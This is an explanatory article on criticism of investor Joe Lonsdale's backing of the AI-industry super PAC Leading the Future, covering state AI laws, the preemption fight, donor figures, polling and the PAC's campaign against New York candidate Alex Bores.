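# Criticisms of Joe Lonsdale's AI political spending and advocacy, and his replies

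## Lonsdale's case against state AI laws and his part in the super PAC, mid-2025

Joe Lonsdale is an American technology investor who opposes most state regulation of artificial intelligence. He is a named backer of Leading the Future (LTF), the largest network of political committees supporting the AI industry. Since the network launched in August 2025, safety groups, journalists and lawmakers have criticized it, and sometimes Lonsdale by name. They accuse a few rich people who profit from AI of spending to block rules that the public wants. Lonsdale replies that a tangle of state rules and exaggerated fear of AI would entrench a few large companies. The dispute grew out of a fight over whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI at all, and it continued through the 2026 congressional elections.

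Lonsdale had a financial stake in that fight and an organization taking part in it. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to governments and companies, and he runs the venture firm 8VC, whose investments include the defense companies Anduril (autonomous weapons) and Saronic (unmanned boats). He also chairs the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Austin that advises state lawmakers on AI bills. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence* advises states to use AI in their own offices, enforce existing kinds of law against fraud, defamation and AI-made child abuse material, and put no new rules on the companies building the tools. Cicero offers lawmakers a model bill to go with it. Its *Rejecting AI Planning* gives the theory behind the advice, which is that rules written in advance lead to regulatory capture, meaning that they come to serve the companies they are meant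 to restrain.

### The moratorium and the case for it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal law on the same subject is called preemption. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas changed the clause so that states would have to hold off regulating AI to receive a share of certain federal funds. Neither version included federal AI rules to replace the state ones. NVCA (2025), the American venture capital trade association, wrote to the Senate majority leader on June 26 in "strong support" of the ten-year moratorium.

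Lonsdale argued for Cruz's provision in his post *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups* while it was still before the Senate. A note at the end discloses his role at Palantir, his investments in "many mission-driven AI companies" and Cicero's work with state lawmakers, but doesn't name the other companies.

Lonsdale begins by writing that state legislatures had seen more than 1,000 AI bills in a year, dozens of them based on European Union rules that "have all but killed the sector in Europe." The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model state laws, also counted more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation*. But only 118 of them became law, and startups don't have to comply with the rest. Lonsdale gives no evidence for his claim about Europe, and most of the EU's AI Act did not yet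 apply when he wrote.

Lonsdale also argues from the Constitution. He describes himself as generally wary of giving Washington more power, but Article I lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and he takes that to include creating a single national market. His example is the early internet. He says the country could not have tolerated a network that was legal in South Dakota and banned in North Dakota, and he credits permissive federal policy for the United States' lead. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also makes the interstate-commerce argument on its policy blog, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the one from the internet. Together the two arguments make a decent case that Congress *may* preempt state AI laws, but Lonsdale's post is weaker than it looks on whether Congress should do so without replacing them. He presents the choice as one between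 a "patchwork regime" (the industry's phrase for differing state laws) and "a coherent national standard," but the provision he was defending would have removed the patchwork without supplying the standard.

Lonsdale writes that states would keep their criminal and civil codes, and that "outcome based" laws would generally survive. He cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets people sue over the misuse of their voice in AI-generated content, and criminal laws against AI-made child sexual abuse material. He opposes "50 different systems regulating the math behind AI." The Cicero Institute's *Guiding Principles for State AI Policy* likewise recommends "outcome-based enforcement." He thus generally accepts laws that punish a harm after it happens, but not laws that impose duties beforehand. This approach works fairly well for a cloned voice, because the singer can hear it and sue, but much less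 well for a job applicant who is rejected by a screening program and never learns that a program was involved. A lawsuit would also do little to remedy the catastrophic accidents that worry safety groups.

The post takes its title from an argument about small companies. Lonsdale writes that the largest technology firms are "thrilled at the idea of a patchwork system" because only they can afford to navigate it. Amazon and Google can keep lawyers in dozens of states, while a startup working on medicine might not bother. His claim that the fixed costs of compliance weigh more on small firms than large ones is plausible for any law that applies to both. But the evidence mostly contradicts his further claim that big companies therefore want the patchwork. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead...*, reports that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had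 both supported the ten-year moratorium. Andreessen Horowitz invests in young companies, so its support fits Lonsdale's account well enough, but OpenAI's does not. Lonsdale also quotes no large company that spoke up for differing state rules.

### How two state laws treat small companies

How much a state law burdens startups depends on whom it covers, and the two best-known state AI laws differ sharply on this.

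California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies only to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious safety incidents. A startup that builds a medical product on someone else's model has no duties as a developer under the law. Lonsdale wrote before SB 53 passed, so his omission of it is understandable. But New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, also aimed at the largest developers, in June 2025, and his argument barely applies to laws of this kind.

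Colorado is a better example for him. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI law, required risk management and impact assessments from developers and users of "high-risk" systems. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the act will never take effect, because Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, weeks before the old law was due to start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The new law covers anyone doing business in Colorado who makes or uses software that materially influences decisions about people's jobs, schooling, loans, insurance, health care or public services.

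Under the new law, a five-person company that sells a program for ranking résumés would have to give its customers documentation of the program's intended and harmful uses, its known limits and the categories of data behind it. An employer using the program would have to tell applicants beforehand, explain a rejection within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Both would have to keep records for three years. LawFuel reports a conditional exemption for employers with 40 or fewer staff but advises readers to check the number against the bill, and Davis Wright Tremaine's summary mentions no such threshold. An exemption for small employers would not obviously help the company selling the program anyway. The burden is real but much lighter than under the 2024 act. The new law drops the impact assessments, only the state attorney general can enforce it, and a company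 will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

Colorado's experience offers evidence both for and against Lonsdale's case. The state passed a law that its own governor thought too burdensome, much as Lonsdale would predict. But legislators then rewrote it, by an overwhelming vote in both chambers, without an order from Congress. The most prominent company fighting the law in court is xAI, which has legal resources that a small startup might lack.

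A newer federal proposal makes the startup argument look even odder. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a draft, released in June 2026 by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, that would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but let states regulate how people use AI. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended both laws like California's and laws like Colorado's. The 2026 draft would seem to remove mainly laws like California's, which spare small companies, and keep many laws like Colorado's, which do not.

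### Why the Senate said no

A reader's comment under Lonsdale's post makes the main objection to preemption, which is that states often moved first to protect people online while Congress lagged. The reader says Illinois led on biometric privacy "before anyone else took it seriously." This is a fair reply to the internet analogy, since Illinois passed its biometric law in 2008 and Congress still has not passed a general privacy law. The Illinois law also requires companies to get consent before they collect a fingerprint or face scan, so it is not obviously "outcome based" in Lonsdale's sense. The Texas Tribune reported in the spring of 2026 that hundreds of AI bills had languished in the current Congress. Supporters of state laws say that waiting for a gridlocked Congress means, in practice, having no rules.

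Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took roughly this position in the Senate, arguing that Congress should not stop states from protecting their residents until it had passed protections of its own. She briefly negotiated with Cruz over a five-year version of the moratorium, then withdrew and offered an amendment to strike the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the deal had collapsed. The vote ended that attempt at a moratorium, and another later that year also failed.

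### How Leading the Future works

Eight weeks after the vote, the industry launched a super PAC, Leading the Future (LTF), to press for the same thing. LTF's launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), said that supporters had already committed more than $100 million. It named as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor Ron Conway, Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

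LTF is a super PAC, so it may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC*, 2025). Strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republicans. Vlasto once worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that LTF is modelled on.

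The announcement described federal and state super PACs that would buy ads in primaries and general elections, along with nonprofits for policy work, scorecards of legislators and "rapid response" campaigns. The first target states were New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The announcement was vague on policy, saying that LTF would oppose measures that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. LTF later said it would back candidates who want a "national regulatory framework," which NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That description is hard to dispute. When the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, prepared its first campaign that autumn, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that its message would be federal regulation in place of state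 regulation.

Most of the super PAC money goes first to LTF, which distributes it to other groups. Think Big spends on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones. LTF gave each of them $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026. It gave each $10 million more in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). There is also a state committee in Florida. In August 2026, Build American AI added Building the Future, a super PAC for supporters of data centers, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Build American AI had about $50 million at the time and, as a nonprofit, does not have to disclose its donors.

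### What Lonsdale gave

The $250,000 figure reported for Lonsdale is correct. NOTUS found it in the network's year-end reports to the Federal Election Commission. The money came from a company called Lonsdale Enterprises, not 8VC, and went to American Mission, not to LTF itself. Information on the other donors in the table comes from NOTUS, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings.

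| Donor | Committee | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | LTF | $25 million | 33% |
| Ben Horowitz | LTF | $25 million | 33% |
| Greg Brockman | LTF | $12.5 million | 16.5% |
| Anna Brockman | LTF | $12.5 million | 16.5% |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 | 0.7% |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | LTF | $100,000 | 0.1% |

The shares are calculated from the $75.85 million that these donors gave. Citation Needed's total is higher, at $80.8 million, apparently because it counts a $5 million transfer from LTF to Think Big twice, but Lonsdale's share is about 0.3% either way. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the network says it has raised more than $140 million, including its nonprofits' money, and his contribution is under 0.2% of that. Even American Mission got only about 1.2% of its income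 from him up to the end of June 2026; LTF supplied the rest.

Lonsdale gave little of LTF's money, so it is wrong to call it "his" super PAC if that means he pays for it. The Brockmans and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz account for about 99% of the disclosed money. Some critics are less clear about who the funders are. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) lists "the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir" among the network's wealthy funders. The Palantir reference may be to Lonsdale, but he left the company's management in 2009 and gave a hundredth of what the Brockmans did.

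Still, Lonsdale was one of a handful of supporters named at the launch, so it is fair to ask him to answer for what the network does. More than $60 million of the network's announced total does not appear in the disclosed receipts above. Lonsdale could have given some of it through Build American AI, and the federal filings would not show it.

His other political giving is larger and more conventional. Citation Needed lists $883,500 from Lonsdale and colleagues at 8VC to 56 recipients, mostly Republican candidates and party committees and none of them LTF committees. Counting all of this as AI money would be hard to justify, but the list includes small gifts to Chris Gober and Jace Yarbrough, two Texas Republicans whom American Mission also supported. By late February 2026, American Mission had spent about $747,000 on Gober alone, roughly three times what Lonsdale had given it.

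## The first criticisms: crypto lobbying and public opinion, from August 2025

The first criticism of LTF came within days of its launch, when reporters noticed that the AI industry had borrowed LTF's method and several of its people from the crypto super PAC Fairshake. Over the following year, critics also cited polls to argue that the public wants AI rules and that the network was spending against the public's wishes. The White House complained instead about party loyalty.

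### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025). The group supported pro-crypto candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few opponents. Someone familiar with the strategy told the *New Yorker* that supporters of crypto would get help, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart."

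Many of the ads did not mention crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from the drug and oil industries. Few voters had strong views on crypto, so an ad about it would not have swayed many of them, but other politicians would still understand the reason for the spending. An employee of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and major Fairshake donor, said the point was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection."

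Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was wary of crypto. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* on the news site Sludge, writes that Fairshake bought $12 million of ads for Brown's Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, in the summer of 2024. The total reached about $40 million by election day, and Brown lost by less than four points. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points the same day, so Brown might well have lost without the ads, but the spending probably still worried senators deciding how to vote on crypto bills. Transformer reports that Fairshake won almost all the races it entered. In July 2025, a month before LTF launched, Congress passed its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, with votes from both parties.

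### What Leading the Future took from Fairshake

The two networks share a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, and some backers. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's top contributors in 2024. Ron Conway gave Fairshake $500,000 but later broke with it in an angry email over the ads against Brown. A year after that, he joined the same venture capitalists in backing LTF. Transformer also points to Chris Lehane, who was behind much of Coinbase's political work in 2024 and is now OpenAI's head of global affairs. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for AI policies that suit the industry.

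Moore points out that LTF's mix of super PACs and nonprofits also follows Fairshake, and that its scorecards resemble those of Stand With Crypto, a group that Coinbase founded. According to a report carried by Newstalk ZB, a New Zealand broadcaster, Fairshake concentrated on Congress, while LTF planned from the start to intervene in some states as well. That difference matters for the dispute over state laws. In the same report, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called the new fund a "Hail Mary pass" by an industry that had just lost the moratorium vote.

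None of these links to Fairshake involves Lonsdale, whom Transformer names only as one of the backers at the launch. But the *Journal* reported at the time that LTF was following Fairshake's model, so he presumably knew what kind of operation he was backing.

Rick Claypool, a research director at Public Citizen, had warned in August 2024 that other industries would copy crypto companies' political spending. Public Citizen is a consumer group that campaigns for limits on money in politics. By Claypool's count, as summarized by White (2024), crypto companies had by then supplied $119 million, or 48% of all the corporate money in that year's federal elections.

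In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, Claypool (2026) calls a super PAC "corporate supremacist" if it puts its business backers' interests ahead of either party or any candidate, and will support or attack politicians of both parties to advance them. He lists Fairshake, LTF, and Win for America, which the online betting companies FanDuel and DraftKings fund. By the end of March, companies in crypto, AI, Big Tech and betting had put $294 million into the 2026 elections, 57% of the corporate money disclosed by then. The three super PACs received $175 million of it.

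The word "corporate" is a little imprecise for LTF. Claypool counts $50 million of its $75.1 million as corporate because he treats that sum as a gift from the firm Andreessen Horowitz, while NOTUS and others attribute it to the firm's two founders personally. This hardly weakens his point, since the founders own much of the firm and profit from its AI investments either way. "Supremacist" is a loaded word for single-issue politics, which many groups practice. Public First, the rival network that favors stricter AI rules, also backs candidates in both parties. Claypool's more serious objection is that the donors stand to make money from the laws they are trying to shape. That is true of Lonsdale as an investor, though his known gift to LTF's network was small.

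### Whether voters treat AI like crypto

Fairshake had an advantage that LTF may lack. Most Americans have never owned cryptocurrency, and a politician who voted the industry's way gained a rich ally while losing almost no votes. Siding with an industry is riskier for a politician if voters dislike that industry and notice its political spending.

AI is more familiar. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted from February 17 to March 20, 2026. In it, 67% said they had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected harm. Nearly half (49%) opposed building new data centers in their area, and 21% were in favor.

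The super PACs appear to have noticed. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed federal filings for the Intercept a few days before the November election. LTF and Public First had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Claypool told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Claypool may be right, but another possible explanation is that primaries in safe seats are good value for a group that wants allies in Congress whichever party controls it, because the primary winner usually takes the seat.

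LTF also did very well in those primaries. Of the 28 candidates it had backed by July 2026, 25 had won, two had not yet faced voters and one had lost, according to a news article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. Backing likely winners would produce much the same record, so this is weak evidence that the money decided any of the races. Still, support from an unpopular industry evidently did not stop most of the candidates who took it from winning. The comparison with crypto seems to describe LTF's method fairly, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting that the method will work equally well.

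### What the polls show about AI rules

Critics can cite many polls, including a nationally representative Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates the survey to September 2025. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition with China, so it would be hard to dismiss the result as a safety group's poll.

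The same survey found that 97% of Americans want AI safety to be subject to rules, but that figure includes some who would be content with self-regulation. When Gallup asked who should write the rules, 54% said the US government, 53% said companies working together, and 16% said each company for itself. People could evidently pick more than one answer.

Public opinion still favored more AI regulation in 2026. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done "too much." Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February said AI was advancing "too quickly," and 2% said "too slowly." In July, 89% of the 1,690 adults in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*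 (2026) supported requiring AI companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems.

But people can want rules without supporting any particular bill. Vigers and Lall say that Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. The Verasight question is closer to real legislation, because California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. But it doesn't measure support for a law like Colorado's on résumé-ranking software, the kind that Lonsdale's argument about startups fits best.

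Polls are also less favorable to critics on whether Washington should override the states, the issue LTF was set up to fight over. LTF could reasonably quote two of them. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, reported by Balara (2026) in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 51% assigned responsibility to the federal government, 54% to the industry and 39% to the states.

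In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, 20% would let states keep making their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but the answers fit well with the Annenberg result. Most people seem willing to let federal rules take precedence, but unwilling to stop states from regulating before those rules exist. The 2025 moratorium, which Lonsdale supported, would have restricted state regulation without federal rules in place.

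Voters can also favor AI rules by a wide margin and still choose candidates on prices or immigration. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, and AI regulation drew the most answers of "about the same," at 24%. Many people apparently did not yet see AI as an issue that separates the parties. And people can want more regulation without trusting the government to do it well. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew finding that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, a view Lonsdale presumably shares.

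### The White House's complaint

LTF annoyed the Trump administration for reasons that had little to do with AI policy. NBC News' *'Slap in the face'* (October 2025) reported that the network had not consulted the White House before its launch. Officials objected that it would support Democrats as well as Republicans, when Democrats needed only three more seats to take the House. They also objected that Vlasto, one of its leaders, had worked for Chuck Schumer. One official said donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world."

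NBC News named Lonsdale among those donors and described him as a vocal Trump supporter. Neither he nor the others responded to its request for comment. The complaint applies less to him than to the network, since most of his known political money, including his gift to the network, went to the Republican side.

The two sides were close on policy. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that LTF would align itself with the views of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. A Trump-aligned rival, Innovation Council Action, later promised a large campaign, but by June 2026 it had missed the main primary fights, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. By then, LTF had spent more than $22 million on them.

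Some on the right objected to the industry's goals. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and public support. A month later, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described growing anger at AI in both parties.

### What LTF and Lonsdale reply

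LTF says it wants one national set of rules rather than no rules. In May 2026 it endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who have all said AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. Vlasto said the network's candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, beats China and protects children and other users.

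The endorsements are decent evidence against the cruder charge that LTF will fight anyone who wants to regulate AI. They do not show what its framework would contain, and Vlasto's statement does not include any duty the framework would place on an AI company. The content matters for the argument from polls because a federal law with real requirements might well satisfy the half of voters who would let states act only until Congress does, but one with few requirements that mainly cancels state laws probably would not. The public is already suspicious of rules drafted by the industry. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought such rules would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

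The network's other argument, that differing state laws would help China, does not seem to persuade many voters either. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that China might take the lead. A poll cannot show whether these voters are right about how harmful losing that lead would be.

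Before LTF existed, Lonsdale had himself accused his opponents of self-interested lobbying. In his 2025 post on the moratorium, he wrote that his side was fighting "politically-connected lobbies that want to stop innovation to protect their own interests." That contrast became harder to defend in August, when he joined some of the country's richest investors in backing a $100 million political network.

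He also reportedly argued on CNBC's *Squawk Box* against populist, state-by-state regulation. The objection to populism is probably the best answer to the polls. Majority support for "rules" does not make any particular rule good, and legislators sometimes pass bad bills because they sound popular. But someone who thinks voters are mistaken should want to change their minds, and Fairshake's method was a way to win without persuading them. LTF has not avoided persuasion entirely, since its nonprofit also planned ads about federal regulation.

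Both replies are about policy, but Claypool objects to letting people with a financial stake spend unlimited sums to reward and punish lawmakers. That objection would apply equally to a super PAC with excellent policies.

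## The campaign against Alex Bores and the charge of hypocrisy, November 2025 to June 2026

In November 2025 LTF announced that the first politician it would try to defeat was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. Bores was running for Congress in the 12th District, a rich and overwhelmingly Democratic part of Manhattan whose longtime congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. LTF opposed him because he had sponsored New York's main AI safety law, but its best-known ads attacked him for having worked for more than four years at Palantir, which Lonsdale co-founded.

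### What the RAISE Act requires

Bores drafted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to stop AI companies from hiding dangers they know about. In Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), he compares the problem to tobacco companies knowing that cigarettes caused cancer and denying it. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms on the scale of a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of such harm and fined violators up to $30 million, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores...*. Bores had already dropped a requirement for outside safety audits because the industry would not accept it.

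Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December with amendments that industry allies describe as a significant retreat. The law makes major AI companies file reports on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks, meaning ones that could injure more than 50 people, according to the Associated Press article *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores (2026) wrote in the Nation that companies must also report serious misuse of their systems. As with California's SB 53, the main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

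LTF called the original bill a "clear example" of patchwork regulation that would help China win the AI race. It went along with the amended version, according to Brown and colleagues, but kept attacking Bores. Most of the campaign against him therefore came after LTF had more or less accepted his law, which suggests it was mainly worried about what he would do in Congress, or what other legislators might do if he won.

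### The ads

Think Big, LTF's committee for Democratic races, did campaign on AI at first. In December 2025, it spent nearly $120,000 on an ad that said the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and cost New York jobs. The ad also tied Bores to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Some of its members fear that AI could destroy humanity. The ad mentioned a fundraiser Bores had co-hosted for Hochul, then showed Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted crypto executive who had funded effective altruist causes, in an orange jumpsuit.

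Josh Vlasto of LTF told Politico that Bores belonged to a "doomer" ecosystem. Bores did have support from people worried about AI, including around $420,000 from donors tied to AI safety groups in the last quarter of 2025 and another $364,000 from employees of major AI labs. But taking that money has nothing to do with Bankman-Fried's fraud.

Bores had expected LTF to avoid the subject of AI because polls favored his side, and the second ad mostly did. In late January 2026, Think Big put an initial $326,000 into the 30-second ad, which was about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. It claimed that Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE." Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and ICE was very unpopular in Manhattan. Another ad, in early February, pointed out that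 Palantir employees were donating to his campaign.

Vlasto explained the choice of subject to Politico, saying that ICE would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that LTF runs whatever campaign is "most effective." His explanation makes it hard to read the ads as a sincere objection to ICE contracts.

### What Bores did at Palantir

Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019, starting as a data scientist and becoming one of the leaders of its federal business, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance*. He says he worked with civilian agencies such as the Justice Department and Veterans Affairs, and never on the ICE contract. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), he said his Justice Department contract covered three types of case, which both sides had to agree on. He said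 he refused when the new Trump administration asked for civil immigration cases in early 2017.

Palantir was already working with ICE when Bores joined. The contract was meant for the branch that investigates crimes such as trafficking, but the Intercept reported in 2017 that the deportation branch was using the software too. Bores says he and other employees wanted the next contract to ban deportation work. When executives refused, he made plans to quit.

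The timing complicates this account slightly. Bores stayed for about two years after critics first raised the issue publicly, and he lined up another job before he left. In 2022 he said he had quit "when they made the decision to renew" without safeguards, but Palantir and ICE did not renew the contract until August 2019, five months after his departure. His campaign says he saw the renewal coming.

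Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) raised further doubts about why Bores left Palantir. As Klein summarized the report, Bores had blamed burnout and travel in his exit interview, and shortly before leaving he was warned about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker. Bores denies that the company disciplined him. He says he retold a story from a client's presentation, and human resources spoke to him once and dropped the matter. He blames the report on Palantir executives who dislike his views on AI regulation. He could have been tired of the travel and also have objected to the ICE contract.

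None of this shows that Bores built anything for ICE, as the ad claimed. His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system, but his campaign says Palantir used the software to read banks' loan records for the Justice Department. The campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad "false and defamatory." According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, Vlasto responded that Bores should disclose, among other things, whether ICE had used the products he worked on. The demand was odd because the ad had already told voters that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." A weaker but accurate ad could have said that Bores helped lead Palantir's government business while the company was serving ICE.

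### Whether the hypocrisy charge applies to Lonsdale

Politico and City & State soon pointed out that LTF's own backers included a Palantir co-founder, as did Wright in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations...* for CNN. Bores told Wright that the people behind the ads had profited from the ICE contract and "are now using those funds to lie to New Yorkers." Klein called the attack "a pretty strong level of political shamelessness." Two current and three former Palantir employees told Fast Company, for *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores...*, that they considered the campaign opportunistic, and some thought it misrepresented Bores's record.

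The charge of hypocrisy is strong against the network, which ran ads presenting work for Palantir as a reason to keep someone out of Congress after taking money from one of the company's founders. Its support for Republicans conflicts with the ads even more. In the same winter that Think Big was denouncing Bores over deportations, American Mission was running ads for Chris Gober, who had helped Elon Musk set up a pro-Trump super PAC. A group that cared about stopping Trump's deportations would have been very unlikely to support Gober.

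The charge is much weaker against Lonsdale himself. Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee* quotes Bores as saying that "the cofounder of Palantir started a Super PAC" to lie about him. Klein listed a Palantir co-founder among LTF's largest donors. Both descriptions exaggerate Lonsdale's role, since his only disclosed gift to the network was $250,000 to American Mission, not Think Big. CNN also corrected Wright's article to clarify that Palantir's current executives were not LTF donors.

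Vlasto made the same point about American Mission when City & State asked about Lonsdale. The article called this "a technical distinction," which seems right for the network, because LTF funds both committees. The distinction matters more for Lonsdale, because no filing shows that his money paid for an ad against Bores.

Lonsdale left Palantir's management in 2009, five years before Bores joined. In 2016, Fortune described him as an adviser who took no part in the company's daily operations. If he still owns Palantir shares, he profits from the ICE contract, as Bores says the network's backers do, but that would not make him responsible for Think Big's choice of ads.

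There is no public evidence that Lonsdale chose the ads, approved them or knew about them in advance. He does not seem to have commented publicly on Bores or the race. Wright quotes him telling CNBC in November 2025 that "crazy populists" were creating a patchwork of rules that would "break all of this," but Lonsdale was talking about AI regulation in general. His silence still counts against him a little, because the ads treated working at a company he helped create as shameful and he could have objected, as Ron Conway did to Fairshake's ads against Sherrod Brown.

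### The money and the result

LTF spent $8.2 million against Bores, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Sledge puts the combined spending on Bores by LTF and Public First, the rival network with donors from Anthropic, at $21.3 million, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million supporting him. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded a separate super PAC for Bores. With that included, spending in support of Bores totaled around $18 million in a Politico tally cited by City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026), more than twice what LTF spent against him.

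This gave LTF a new argument. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Some of Bores's opponents made similar arguments, including Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, who told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Bores replied that the fight was between people who wanted to regulate powerful companies and people who did not.

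On June 23, 2026, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, by 39% to 35%. Schlossberg came third with 11%. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts the result as one of LTF's first victories in a competitive election.

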